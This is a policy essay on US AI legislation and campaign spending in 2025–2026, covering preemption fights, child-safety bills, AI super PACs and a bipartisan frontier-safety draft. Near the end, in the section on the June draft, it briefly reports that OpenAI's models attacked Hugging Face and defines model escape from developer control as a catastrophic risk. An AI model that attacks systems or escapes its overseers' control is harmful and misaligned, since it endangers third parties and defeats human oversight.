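Leicht doubts that a safety group can win lasting additions to other bills by staying in a broad coalition. The group might persuade its partners to use a child-safety bill to strengthen CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, or to add provisions for more disclosure by AI developers to a jobs bill. But sponsors revise a bill repeatedly as they look for votes, and they can cut any line whose supporters have no leverage. In his view, a clause survives only if someone whose vote the sponsors need would rather see the bill fail than pass without it.

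Suppose, for example, that a Senate bill on children and chatbots also requires frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks. With that clause, the bill has 57 of the 60 votes it needs. Dropping the clause would win over five senators who dislike the testing and lose one who cares about it, so the bill would pass with 61 votes. This could happen even if the other 56 original supporters all liked the testing requirement, because they want the rest of the bill more.

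If dropping the clause would lose three senators instead of one, the total is 57 + 5 − 3, or 59, and neither version passes. The sponsor now has to bargain with those three, who might accept a weaker clause requiring developers to publish the results of tests they already run. If this satisfies three of the five objectors and keeps all the original supporters, the bill passes with exactly 60 votes. With only one holdout, the clause would have been dropped entirely.

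But their threat has to be believable. A senator who votes against a child-safety bill because it doesn't adequately address biological weapons will struggle to explain this to voters, and the sponsor knows it. Leicht also expects the accelerationists' super PAC to exploit the fact that child-safety provisions are more popular than frontier ones. It may be unable to defeat a bill about children, but it can press Congress to remove a frontier clause that few voters would miss.

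The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) shows that determined backers can keep a clause in a bill without getting the bill passed. The Senate version would give online platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent harms to minors such as sexual exploitation, eating disorders and compulsive use. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 266 votes to 117. Its version of KOSA had no duty of care, only a provision that platforms adopt reasonable policies and procedures. According to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*, the Senate sponsors, Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said they would not support a bill without the duty. The duty stayed in the Senate text, but the two chambers had still not resolved their disagreement in early November.

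No one as important to a child-safety bill has made the same threat over a clause on frontier AI. Leicht's account fits best when safety advocates are adding something to another group's bill. A clause is much less likely to be dropped when the bill's sponsor cares about it, as Scott Wiener did when he wrote SB 53, because the sponsor decides which concessions to offer.

### The case for supporting narrower bills

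Safety advocates have reasons to support narrower bills even if nobody will add a clause on frontier AI. Some of these bills prevent serious harm. A small organisation that works on them also learns how to draft amendments and count votes, and gives legislators a reason to trust it later. A law might also create an office or a reporting system that regulators could eventually use for frontier AI.

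The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the main federal example. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it without objection and the House passed it 409 to 2. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, credits Ted Cruz with leading the effort. The law lets victims get the images taken down without depending on a platform's goodwill, which is a sufficient reason to support it.

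Any benefit for frontier safety is much harder to find. Three days after Trump signed the act, the House passed the moratorium as part of its budget bill, and Cruz then wrote the Senate's version. Any trust the camps had built by cooperating on deepfakes did not extend to letting states regulate frontier developers.

The act also put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of enforcing the removal rule. In principle, that experience with AI could later help the agency supervise frontier companies. But in July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, denied that the FTC had that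 power. Whatever a court decides, giving an agency new responsibilities helps safety advocates only if its leaders want to use them for safety.

The result was similar at state level with California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Newsom signed in October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. Operators must tell people they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Injured users can sue operators.

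From 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. That office has no reason to hire people who can judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 243 therefore did not set up a system that frontier regulation could use, but it did not hinder such regulation either, since the same legislature passed both laws in one session.

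Narrow laws helped safety advocates indirectly in July 2025, when the moratorium's threat to Tennessee's ELVIS Act gave Blackburn a reason to oppose it. Her vote probably helped advocates more than any office or procedure in the laws themselves.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked at Google, tried to address both child safety and catastrophic risk in one 2026 bill, HB 286. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan and, if minors were likely to use their chatbots, a child protection plan. The child protection requirement would have started at one million monthly users. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

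According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah House committee approved, without dissent, an AI bill that included a child protection plan. On 12 February the White House told the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate despite the plan's appeal.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia says he withdrew the bill and will reintroduce it. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning, though the result does not prove that voters wanted the bill.

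### The White House framework of March 2026

The Take It Down Act and SB 243 do not address catastrophic risk. Supporting such laws takes some of safety advocates' time and political attention, but it leaves SB 53 and similar laws in force. Other bills would preempt existing state laws on catastrophic risk without supplying an equivalent, leaving the country with fewer rules on frontier AI. The two kinds of bill can look alike to voters, because their visible duties may concern only children or deepfakes.

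The White House proposed such a cancellation on 20 March 2026, in a four-page legislative framework for Congress. The first of its seven parts dealt with children. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages in a way that protected privacy, and would need features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents would get more control over privacy settings and screen time.

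Other parts would stop data centres from raising household electricity bills, help the police deal with AI scams, and leave the main copyright disputes to the courts. Congress would consider giving people a federal right over their voice and likeness. It would also bar the government from pressuring AI companies to change lawful content for political reasons, and would fund worker training. It would not create a new federal AI regulator.

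Under the seventh part, on preemption, states could not regulate the development of AI models or penalise developers when other people used their models unlawfully. They also could not place an "undue burden" on using AI for anything that would be lawful without it. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their control over where companies build data centres, and their rules for how state agencies use AI.

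Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* identifies state laws on frontier developers, along with Colorado's AI Act, as the chief targets of preemption. The White House's stated reason for preemption was that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. That is a good argument for federal rules, but the framework, like the 2025 moratorium, included no rules on frontier risk.

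The framework's only proposal on frontier risk was that national-security agencies acquire enough technical skill to understand the most capable models, and plan for any dangers in consultation with the developers. This could be useful, because a government needs to understand a model to respond well to an emergency. But no company would have had to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an incident. Just Security notes that the framework would have imposed obligations on developers only for child safety.

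Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework overrode state laws where they mattered most and replaced them with essentially nothing. He saw it as largely an attempt to get rid of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He could imagine accepting it if it exempted state laws on frontier risk and Congress wrote the rest well. He and Dean Ball, who supported the framework as a whole, both praised its section on free speech. They agreed on limiting the government's power over what AI systems may express, but disagreed about what should happen to state safety laws.

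"Essentially nothing" is a fair description for frontier risk. In early June Trump signed an executive order that included testing of frontier models before release, but Axios reported that the testing was voluntary. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

The framework's phrase "undue burden" comes from court decisions about interstate commerce, in which judges often weigh the burden a state law imposes against its local benefits. Just Security points out that the framework included no such balancing. A state might therefore be unable to defend an expensive safety requirement by showing how many deaths it could prevent.

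Courts would also have had to distinguish laws on developing AI from laws on using it. Just Security raises the question of how to classify a law that requires developers to report their safety tests but not to run any, which is close to what SB 53 does. Even a law like SB 243 would have been at some risk, because it protects children through rules written specifically for AI, while the framework referred to preserving generally applicable laws. Child-safety groups could not assume that the framework would preserve their state laws, even though its first section covered children.

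### The package of June 2026

The White House next looked for votes in the Senate. On 8 June, Axios reported that the White House was negotiating a package in which Congress would preempt some state AI laws and the administration would support several bills that had stalled in the Senate. Blackburn led the talks. The White House needed her because she had wrecked the previous year's compromise with Cruz. Her office confirmed the main contents of the new package.

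The package would include three measures, none of which deals with catastrophic risk. The first is the Senate version of KOSA, which would impose a duty of care and let children and parents switch off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The second is the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right in each person's voice and likeness and require platforms to remove unauthorised AI copies. The third is age verification, which press reports linked to the App Store Accountability Act. That bill would require app stores to check every user's age and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

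This was almost the reverse of Leicht's proposal, which put frontier safety in the bargain and left objections about children to separate bills. Zweifel-Keegan names the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and an anti-rape organisation among the groups that met White House officials. None of the advocacy groups he names works mainly on catastrophic risk. Apple, Meta, Google and xAI reportedly had a separate meeting. Groups asked to add age checks on pornography sites and the GUARD Act, which would restrict minors' use of AI companions.

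The package's effect on state frontier AI laws would have depended on how much it preempted. Blackburn's office told Axios that it was not "blanket pre-emption" of all laws on AI or child safety. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, explains that Blackburn's office described it as "subject-matter" preemption, so states would lose power only over the topics in the package. On that reading, SB 53 would have survived, because nothing in the package dealt with frontier developers. State laws on children and deepfakes would have been more likely to be preempted than state laws on catastrophic risk.

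Some White House officials wanted far more. The Lion's *GOP faces last chance pre-midterms to protect kids online* quotes Daniel Cochrane, who had moved from the Heritage Foundation to the Institute for Family Studies, as saying that the language on preemption would "make or break the deal". He insisted that a bill should override state law only where it supplied federal protection, and promised to oppose anything broader. Cochrane was talking about children and never mentioned catastrophic risk, but his rule would also have protected SB 53. Safety advocates could therefore benefit from having him as an ally, provided that he held to this rule and did not settle for an exemption covering only child-safety laws.

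Another advocate for KOSA worried even about the narrow version, because Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition, partly because of preemption and partly because the App Store Accountability Act might shift some responsibility for children from Meta to Apple and Google. Meta's change of position gave child-safety groups a good reason to wait for the text before endorsing the package. It does not prove that the package was weak, since a company may have several reasons to accept a bill.

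On 17 June, Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026) reported that Blackburn would soon introduce the package. A week later, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) described troubled negotiations. Child-safety groups disliked preempting state laws, White House factions disagreed about how far to go, and the House and Senate were far apart on KOSA.

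Supporters of the separate bills also found other routes. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a deepfakes bill in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), and the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA in August. On 30 September, Blumenthal tried to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected.

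On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress to pass the Senate's version of KOSA. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* notes that the bill would set a minimum standard and let states go further. Because KOSA alone would have left stronger state protections for children in place, the White House's condition looks like a bigger sacrifice for the groups that wanted the bill.

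By mid-November senators had put a different measure into a package of amendments to their annual defence bill. It would let more victims of online child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, adds that a bill allowing people to sue over sexual deepfakes had passed the Senate in January but was still waiting in the House. The White House's offer was weaker because these measures could advance without a bargain over preemption.

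The combined package had not become law by the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast wrote on 29 November that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year had been an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take office in January must be reintroduced.

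### Opposition from libertarians

Free-market groups had campaigned for preemption since 2024, but several rejected this way of getting it. R Street called the reported compromise a bad deal. Its first objection was to KOSA's duty of care. It argued that a platform cannot easily tell which posts or features will make a teenager anxious, so it will hide lawful material to avoid blame. It also argued that the FTC would decide what counted as reasonable care, and could use that power against speech the government disliked.

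Loesel, writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes the same argument. He adds that the App Store Accountability Act would treat a weather app or a Bible app like a gambling app, so adults would have to prove their identity to download harmless software. Both groups also fear that under the NO FAKES Act, platforms would delete satire and other protected speech as soon as somebody complained. Loesel notes that the user would then bear the cost of getting it restored.

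These objections also come from outside the right. Biometric Update reports that the American Civil Liberties Union opposes both KOSA and the House's KIDS Act on First Amendment grounds. The objections are somewhat weaker against KOSA's later text than against the version R Street criticised, which the Senate had passed in 2024. The committee version of August 2026 refers to certain clinically diagnosable anxiety and depressive disorders linked to compulsive use. It also does not require age checks, though the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expects that some companies may adopt them anyway to identify children.

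R Street's second objection was to the preemption itself. It feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, with so many exceptions that states could keep their existing AI rules and add more, while companies also had to obey new federal rules on speech. Loesel thought the package would give up free expression for a narrow and still undefined limit on state laws. Both groups therefore wanted Congress to keep the subjects separate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-technology think tank, gave similar advice in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children’s Safety* (2026).

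Safety advocates had the opposite worry, that preemption might reach too far. A broad version could have cancelled SB 53 and the RAISE Act in exchange for laws on social media and celebrity likenesses. Safety advocates had no particular reason to object to the duty of care, which some of their allies had spent years campaigning for. Both sides could oppose the package, but no change to its preemption clause would satisfy both. Limiting preemption to the subjects in the package would remove the safety advocates' main complaint but make R Street's worse. Broadening it would turn safety advocates firmly against the bill, and although R Street would get more of what it wanted on state law, the speech rules would remain.

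This is a weaker basis for an alliance than the one that defeated the 2025 moratorium, when opponents could all vote to delete a single section. In 2026 a negotiator could win over one side of the alliance by offering it a better clause. Safety advocates would have been easier to satisfy, because their only essential demand was that the bill leave frontier AI law alone.

Leaving out catastrophic risk also does not make a bill acceptable to a libertarian senator. Paul objected that KOSA's duty of care would push platforms to restrict lawful speech. In *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Ibrahim (2026) defended him on the same grounds. Two weeks earlier, Paul had blocked an AI "kill switch" bill by his fellow Republican John Kennedy, which was much closer to safety advocates' concerns. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's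 AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, reports that Paul wanted a better understanding of AI regulation first.

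## Campaign spending by the two camps in 2025 and 2026

While these bills stalled, both camps spent money to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Accelerationists launched Leading the Future in August 2025, and safety advocates responded a few months later with Public First. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

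### The two networks

Four people supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's known money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. These figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that Molly White compiles from election filings. The main committee funds Think Big, which focuses on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which focuses on Republican ones. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

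The leaders of the Leading the Future network are Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide and former spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The network wants a single federal framework that overrides stronger state rules. It says it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

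Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes its purpose as supporting candidates who want to regulate AI. It has a Democratic arm called the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a Republican arm called the Defending Our Values PAC, and a nonprofit called Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while its opponents spent heavily, and that the nonprofit opposed freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business.

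Both networks announced much larger sums than their super PACs reported. Axios gives the announced totals in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer has the filings for Public First's two party committees in *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a wider count of spending, but relies on Public First's own number for that network.

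| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by the network's account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 | Axios |
| Super PAC receipts in filings | $80.8 million | $29.2 million (party committees only, to September) | Citation Needed; Transformer |
| Candidate spending in filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million (party committees only) | Citation Needed; Transformer |
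| Spending by wider counts | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | NDTV Profit |

The nonprofit arms probably explain much of the difference. NOTUS reports that a nonprofit can run "issue ads" about a candidate's record on AI without reporting them to election regulators, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". It has to tell the tax authorities only how much it raised that year, so outsiders cannot confirm either network's full total.

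Public First's funding is harder to trace than its rival's because about 80% of the money its two party committees had received by September came from its own nonprofit. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this ironic for a group that wants AI companies to be more open. Even Anthropic's share is uncertain. In June a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had given nothing beyond the first $20 million, but in September Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic.

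### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $133 million in the 2024 elections, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. They spent over $40 million of this helping Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and about $10 million opposing Democrat Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Fairshake also spent about $10 million on each of two successful Democratic Senate candidates, which made it harder for either party to treat it as an enemy.

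After a few such defeats, a super PAC does not need to attack every critic. Politicians can compare the votes they would gain by criticising the industry with the votes they would lose if attacked, multiplied by the chance of an attack. For cryptocurrency, the gain was close to zero. Leicht argues that few policymakers felt strongly about it and few voters would reward them for resisting, so even a small chance of attack kept them quiet.

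He expected the strategy to work less well for AI because voters care about the technology's effects. A politician may win more votes by criticising AI companies than an attack would lose. An attack can also give the candidate publicity, and donors on the other side can match the spending. The super PAC would then have to win the particular races it cared about, which costs far more than relying on politicians' fear of being attacked. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, adds that Fairshake had defended a product that only a small minority of Americans owned, while public anger at the AI industry was growing rapidly.

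The model also depends on clear victories, because other politicians have less reason to fear the spending if they can believe that a defeated colleague would have lost anyway. Months before New York's primary, Leicht's *Failing the Future* predicted that people would dispute the effect of the money even if its first target lost.

### New York's 12th district

That first target was Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who wrote New York's RAISE Act. A former computer engineer, he had worked at the data company Palantir and said he left over its immigration enforcement work. In late 2025 he was one of many Democrats hoping to succeed Representative Jerrold Nadler in Manhattan, and Weigel did not consider him near the front of the field. Bores used the attention to present himself as the candidate the industry feared.

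Leading the Future's first advertisements appeared in December 2025. One attacked Bores, and another supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas. The Gober advertisement was about American technology investment and the race with China, and did not mention AI directly. Gold reports that the two advertisements were part of a seven-figure campaign.

Bores warned that the spending would discourage other legislators from regulating AI, which was the purpose of the Fairshake model. Public First then spent heavily to help him. Brown and colleagues counted $7.6 million spent against Bores by mid-June, and more than $10 million spent for him by groups that Anthropic partly funded. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million. Leading the Future's final spending against Bores was $8.2 million, according to filings, and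 Public First's spending for him was about $15 million, according to Stan.

Bores came second on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leicht gives a different figure in *The Flood*, an essay he wrote after the primary, where he says that even $19 million could not win the seat for Bores. Public First does not seem to have spent that much, because its Democratic committee reported spending only $18.5 million on all its candidates for the whole cycle. The two networks together spent about $23 million on the race, so $19 million is not their total either. Leicht may have added Larsen's pledge to Public First's $15 million, which would make $18.5 million, but the pledge does not prove that Larsen paid.

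Several observers treated the result as a success for Leading the Future. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign-finance rules, told Scripps News that the industry's spending was "absolutely working". Bores blamed AI "oligarchs". But Leicht finds neither side's account convincing, since Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start. The available facts mostly support Leicht. Bores began as an outsider, the two networks together spent more for him than against him, and he finished second to a candidate with similar views on AI. These facts don't show how he would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

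The attack also hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the race that Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. Public First Action told Axios that anger at the industry's spending had helped it raise money. In June, Democratic organisers started a third group, Guardrails Alliance, with backing from tech workers, to oppose the industry's super PACs.

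Leading the Future did not repeat its attack on Bores against other candidates. According to the filings in Citation Needed, it spent $8.2 million against Democrats, apparently all of it against Bores, and nothing against Republicans. Fairshake's reputation rested on the defeat of several candidates it had opposed, while Leading the Future had only one such defeat, and people disagreed about what caused it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats in November with Public First's help.

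Some politicians may still have kept quiet. Leicht writes that congressional leaders encouraged members to take no position on AI because the two networks' spending turned every race into an argument about it. If so, Public First contributed to the silence that Leading the Future wanted, although more politicians might have kept quiet if Bores had been left undefended.

### The November 2026 midterms

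According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate 56 to 44. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans.

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit counted. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 had won. These win rates are weak evidence of either network's influence, because Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. According to HR NEWS, a late October analysis by *The Intercept* found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections.

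Leading the Future made its largest general-election gamble in the South Carolina Senate race. It spent $5.2 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, including her primary runoff, partly through Building the Future, a committee it created to support candidates who favour data centres. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

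The national swing explains most of these results better than AI money does. The president's party usually loses midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Elon Musk spent more than five times as much as all the AI super PACs combined and still lost his main race in Texas. Republicans lost close races whichever network had helped them. In Alabama, for example, Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques's primary. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) notes that he lost the general election even though legislators had redrawn the district to favour his party. Democrats backed by either network often won.

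Safety advocates also lost a useful Republican in the swing when Susan Collins was defeated in Maine. She had come out against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws before most of her Republican colleagues did.

The effect of campaign money is easier to see in primaries, because the candidates share a party. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, against a progressive challenger. She won narrowly, so the money could have decided the race. But such spending can work even if voters do not care about AI, because it also makes a candidate better known.

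In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. Before the election, however, HR NEWS noted that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Someone who would not name AI unprompted may still call it important when a pollster asks about it.

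Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night. This is clearer evidence than the candidates' results, because ballot measures carry no party label, but it concerns data centres rather than frontier safety. Carson argues in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that the appeal of AI safety will force both parties to be critical of technology companies in 2028.

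Fairshake's reputation also suffered. It spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

### Whether the money made a deal harder

Leicht wanted a bargain between safety advocates and accelerationists before the midterms. In his later essays, he argues that the super PACs pushed the camps further apart, because once one network endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to attack, both to keep that person out of Congress and to avoid looking weak. A moderate who wants frontier safety rules and some preemption risks losing support from both sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson also leads, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over a bill that combined frontier safety rules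 with preemption.

But the spending may have improved safety advocates' bargaining position. If Leading the Future had beaten Bores without opposition and then moved on to other sponsors of AI bills, accelerationists would have had little reason to offer concessions. Some politicians Leading the Future supported do not share its views. NDTV Profit reports that it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winner of Florida's election for governor, who then backed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat it also supported, wants "federal guardrails" on AI.

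Leading the Future still has ways to block a bill. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, made the same point after the election and advised anyone serious about AI regulation to seek "a broad coalition". He may have been inviting the other side to negotiate or reminding it that his side can wait.

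There is more evidence that accelerationist donors moderated than that their main organisation did. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht had urged them to stop attacking moderates and to pass a law that pro-technology politicians could defend in 2028. He expected the law to need at least an active labour policy and some outside oversight of AI companies. He was encouraged by OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Blueprint*, which proposed large changes to prepare society for AI, but he suspected the company might want good publicity more than legislation. He did not expect Leading the Future to change, and proposed that moderate accelerationists fund separate groups.

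Conway has since started his own effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### One safety funder or many

Safety advocates may soon have much more money. Leicht expects employees of frontier developers to become very rich when their companies go public, and many of these employees care about AI safety. He argues that if they all gave to Public First and its close partners, opponents could attack the donors as a single faction, and one strategic mistake would affect the whole movement.

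He wants many separate organisations. One might appeal to national-security conservatives, another to moderates who like technology, and another to left-wing populists who would refuse help from anyone connected with an AI company. Each could defend frontier safety in terms its side accepts, even if they disagreed about jobs, copyright or preemption. Such a range of groups would suit a bill that needs 60 Senate votes. It would also reflect the donors' disagreements, since some want to restrict the release of powerful models while others think gradual public release is the safest way to learn about them.

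Leicht accepts that these groups would sometimes fight one another, but he would prefer that to a consensus on policies nobody has much reason to be sure of. He admits that designing a political system around rich donors' preferences looks undemocratic, but he thinks the money will arrive whether or not anyone prepares for it.

The case for one concentrated effort, as Leicht summarises it, is that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. On this view, safety donors should join that coalition and support it with all their money. A single organisation can also act quickly. Public First could put $15 million into one primary, whereas ten smaller groups might each have waited for another to pay.

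Leicht replies that extra money buys less and less. A modest sum is enough to persuade a politician to take up the issue and to help find language that suits their voters. Getting that politician elected is much harder, as New York showed, and the other side can respond to a conspicuous campaign for a fraction of its cost.

Concentrated money is better for defending a politician whom a rival super PAC has singled out, while separate groups are better placed to win Republican votes. Public First tries to do both through a Democratic and a Republican committee, but the Democratic one has spent more than twice as much, and both depend on the same nonprofit. Unless new groups have visibly different donors, opponents will still describe them all as one network.

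If the groups were separate, a legislator could also ask several of them for an endorsement and adopt the policy of whichever demanded least, much as an AI developer might look for a lenient auditor. A weak bill could then have the approval of an AI safety organisation, and the stricter groups would have to spend money explaining why that approval meant little.

New groups also cannot start work as soon as donations arrive, because they first need tested messages, some record of past spending, and senior staff whom congressional offices already trust. Leicht therefore wants established foundations to start building these groups now, and future donors to announce in advance which policies they would pay to support.

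## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, 2026

While the super PACs were spending on primaries, two members of the House attempted the kind of trade Ball and Leicht had recommended. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law that combined binding safety rules for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. They narrowed the ban in July, and in November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Congress had passed none of these versions by early December.

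### How a Republican and a Democrat came to write one bill

Obernolte had promoted the 2025 moratorium in the House. Its defeat, and the failure to add preemption to that year's defence bill, suggested that Republicans could not override state AI laws alone. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat willing to publicly support preemption. Trahan, who had previously favoured more oversight of AI, wrote that she agreed to work with him because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

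Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters and Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin also joined in releasing the 269-page draft. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

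Neither party's leaders appeared to support the draft. House Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI programme for the midterms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and the White House had not taken a position. Five days after publishing the draft, Trahan told reporters she was open to changes but thought something had to happen that year, Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported.

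### What the June draft would have done

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model could do this by giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

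Large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, would have to publish and follow a safety framework. The sponsors copied some of these duties almost word for word from California's SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

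Under the federal definition, loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 apparently let OpenAI treat its models' attack on Hugging Face as exempt from reporting, which would have been harder under the federal definition.

According to Broadband Breakfast, large developers would also have to hire an IVO, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, every six months and give it full access to their records, staff and systems. The IVO would check whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The draft would also have made IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, even if the audit was careless. The main restraint on an IVO would be the threat of losing its licence.

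The draft would make CAISI a permanent agency, give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and let it collect fees and pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. It also contained measures for other constituencies, such as grants for AI education, heavier penalties for fraud committed with AI, and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, a requirement that employers disclose when AI contributes to mass layoffs.

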